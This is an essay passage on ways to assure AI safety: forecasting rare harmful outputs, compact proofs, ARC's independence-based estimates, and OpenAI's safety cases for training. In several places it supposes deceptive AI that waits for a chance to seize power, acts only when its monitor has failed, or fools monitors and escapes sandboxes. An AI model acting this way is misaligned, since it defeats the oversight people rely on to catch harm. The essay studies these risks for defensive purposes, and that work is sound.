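A test that records only success or failure misses how close each success came to being a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this for each query. A language model's replies to the same query vary, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the reply will show the unwanted behaviour. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text, so they can detect a chance of one in 100 million without collecting 100 million replies.

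The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

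They fit the constants c and k to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore produce no failures, yet the formula could still predict from its scores that somebody will find a query that works one time in ten.

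Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

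These forecasts are useful, but they are not upper bounds, because they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that the dangerous end of that distribution follows the same pattern beyond the sample. Suppose one query in a million contains a signal that always makes the model misbehave. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one, and the elicitation probabilities of the other queries may not reflect the risk. An AI that waits for a real opportunity to seize power could behave this way, leaving testers no near misses to extrapolate from.

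### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover every possible input, including ones no tester would think of. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues showed how to derive such proofs from an understanding of how a network works. They studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one layer and some of the usual components. The networks' only task was to pick the largest number from a short list, and the proofs gave lower bounds on how often they did so correctly.

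The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list, which gives its exact accuracy. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but about 281 trillion lists of eight.

A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the network gets its answers. Suppose the network gives most weight to the largest number in the list and copies that number to its output. A proof can then check each possible largest number against each possible rival, only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and assume that everything it hasn't checked interferes as much as possible. This takes much less computing but gives a looser bound. A proof based on a better explanation relies less on worst-case assumptions. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), accurate explanations lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs, and a bound without an explanation is usually vacuous.

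Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and a proof has to allow for all the leftover errors adding up in the same direction. With 100 errors of up to 0.1 each, the worst-case total is 10. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 1. The gap between these totals grows with the size of the network.

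In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every case, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These networks were small enough that a computer could also have checked every case. Checking every case is impossible for a large language model, and nobody has an explanation of how one works that is complete enough to replace such a check.

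A larger network would also raise a problem that a better proof can't solve. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. "Pick the largest number" is easy to state formally, but nobody has written a formal statement of "do what your makers intend", so even a flawless proof might prove the wrong thing.

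### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. ARC has pursued this idea since Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in 2022. They started from the observation that mathematicians often get good estimates by treating quantities as independent until they notice a reason not to.

For example, we can estimate the number of twin primes, or pairs of primes that differ by two, below a million. There are 78,498 primes in that range, so a random number has a 7.85% chance of being prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000 = 6,162 pairs.

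But they are not independent. Every prime except 2 is odd, and if n is odd, so is n + 2. Allowing for this doubles the estimate to 12,324. But a prime n above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, n + 2 is a multiple of 3. So the chance that n + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is only a half, instead of the usual two-thirds, and the estimate falls by a quarter to 9,243. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about 8,136. The true number is 8,169.

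With each correction we learned more about how the two events are related, but we could use the estimate throughout. It never became a proof, because an undiscovered relationship could always change it. ARC hopes to do the same with neural networks, starting with a rough estimate of how often a network will fail and revising it as researchers find relationships between the network's parts.

Such estimates could cover failures too rare to see in tests. Suppose an AI would do serious harm only if it produced a dangerous plan and its monitor also failed, and each happens once in a thousand tasks. If the two are independent, they happen together once in a million tasks, a rate that would take three million trials without a failure to confirm. But if the AI produces dangerous plans only when it can tell that the monitor has failed, the true rate is one in a thousand, and the estimate is too low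 by a factor of a thousand. The estimate therefore relies on the untested premise that researchers have found every relationship that matters, and a deceptive AI would create the kind that is most dangerous to miss.

The work is still at an early stage. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce a particular piece of text in response to artificial prompts. Jones and colleagues describe this as the closest work to their own. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), as test cases for understanding networks completely. The largest one ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, while leading language models have many billions.

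### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough alone, so developers have to combine them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

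By September 2026, OpenAI wanted to apply this to training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

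Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") that the case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well sandboxes contain it, and whether monitors would catch it misbehaving. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and several senior leaders each have a veto. If a new discovery, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

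In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also brought in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
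2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce any.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the developers could detect it.

The second and third claims are that nobody has seen any subversion, so their value as evidence depends on the fourth, that a subversive model's reasoning is detectable. Suppose the tests catch a subversive model 90% of the time if its reasoning is detectable and 10% of the time if it isn't, and never flag an honest model. If we are 80% sure of the fourth claim, we should expect the tests to miss a subversive model 26% of the time. Clean results then have a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in favour of honesty. Improving the tests so that they always catch detectable reasoning would raise the ratio only to 5.6, while becoming certain of the fourth claim would raise it to 10.

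Safety cases also tend to rely on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. But a second layer adds little if it fails against the same attacks as the first. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, an AI capable enough to escape a sandbox is probably also better than average at fooling a monitor.

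David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over". According to *‘Time for trial and error is over’* in The Business Times, he wants safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. Those industries get their confidence from how they design systems as well as from documents. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers who need very high reliability keep designs simple and change as little as possible from one trusted version to the next. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that rigorous checking is practical only if engineers design a system to be checked. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release substantially different models within months of each other, and training produces networks that nobody designed to be easy to check.

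Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they list risks and answer each one. Such a case assumes the list is complete, much as the report on igniting the atmosphere covered only the reactions its authors had considered. Having someone write a dissent is a sensible way to look for missing risks, but an AI more capable than the dissenter may find one the dissenter could not have imagined.
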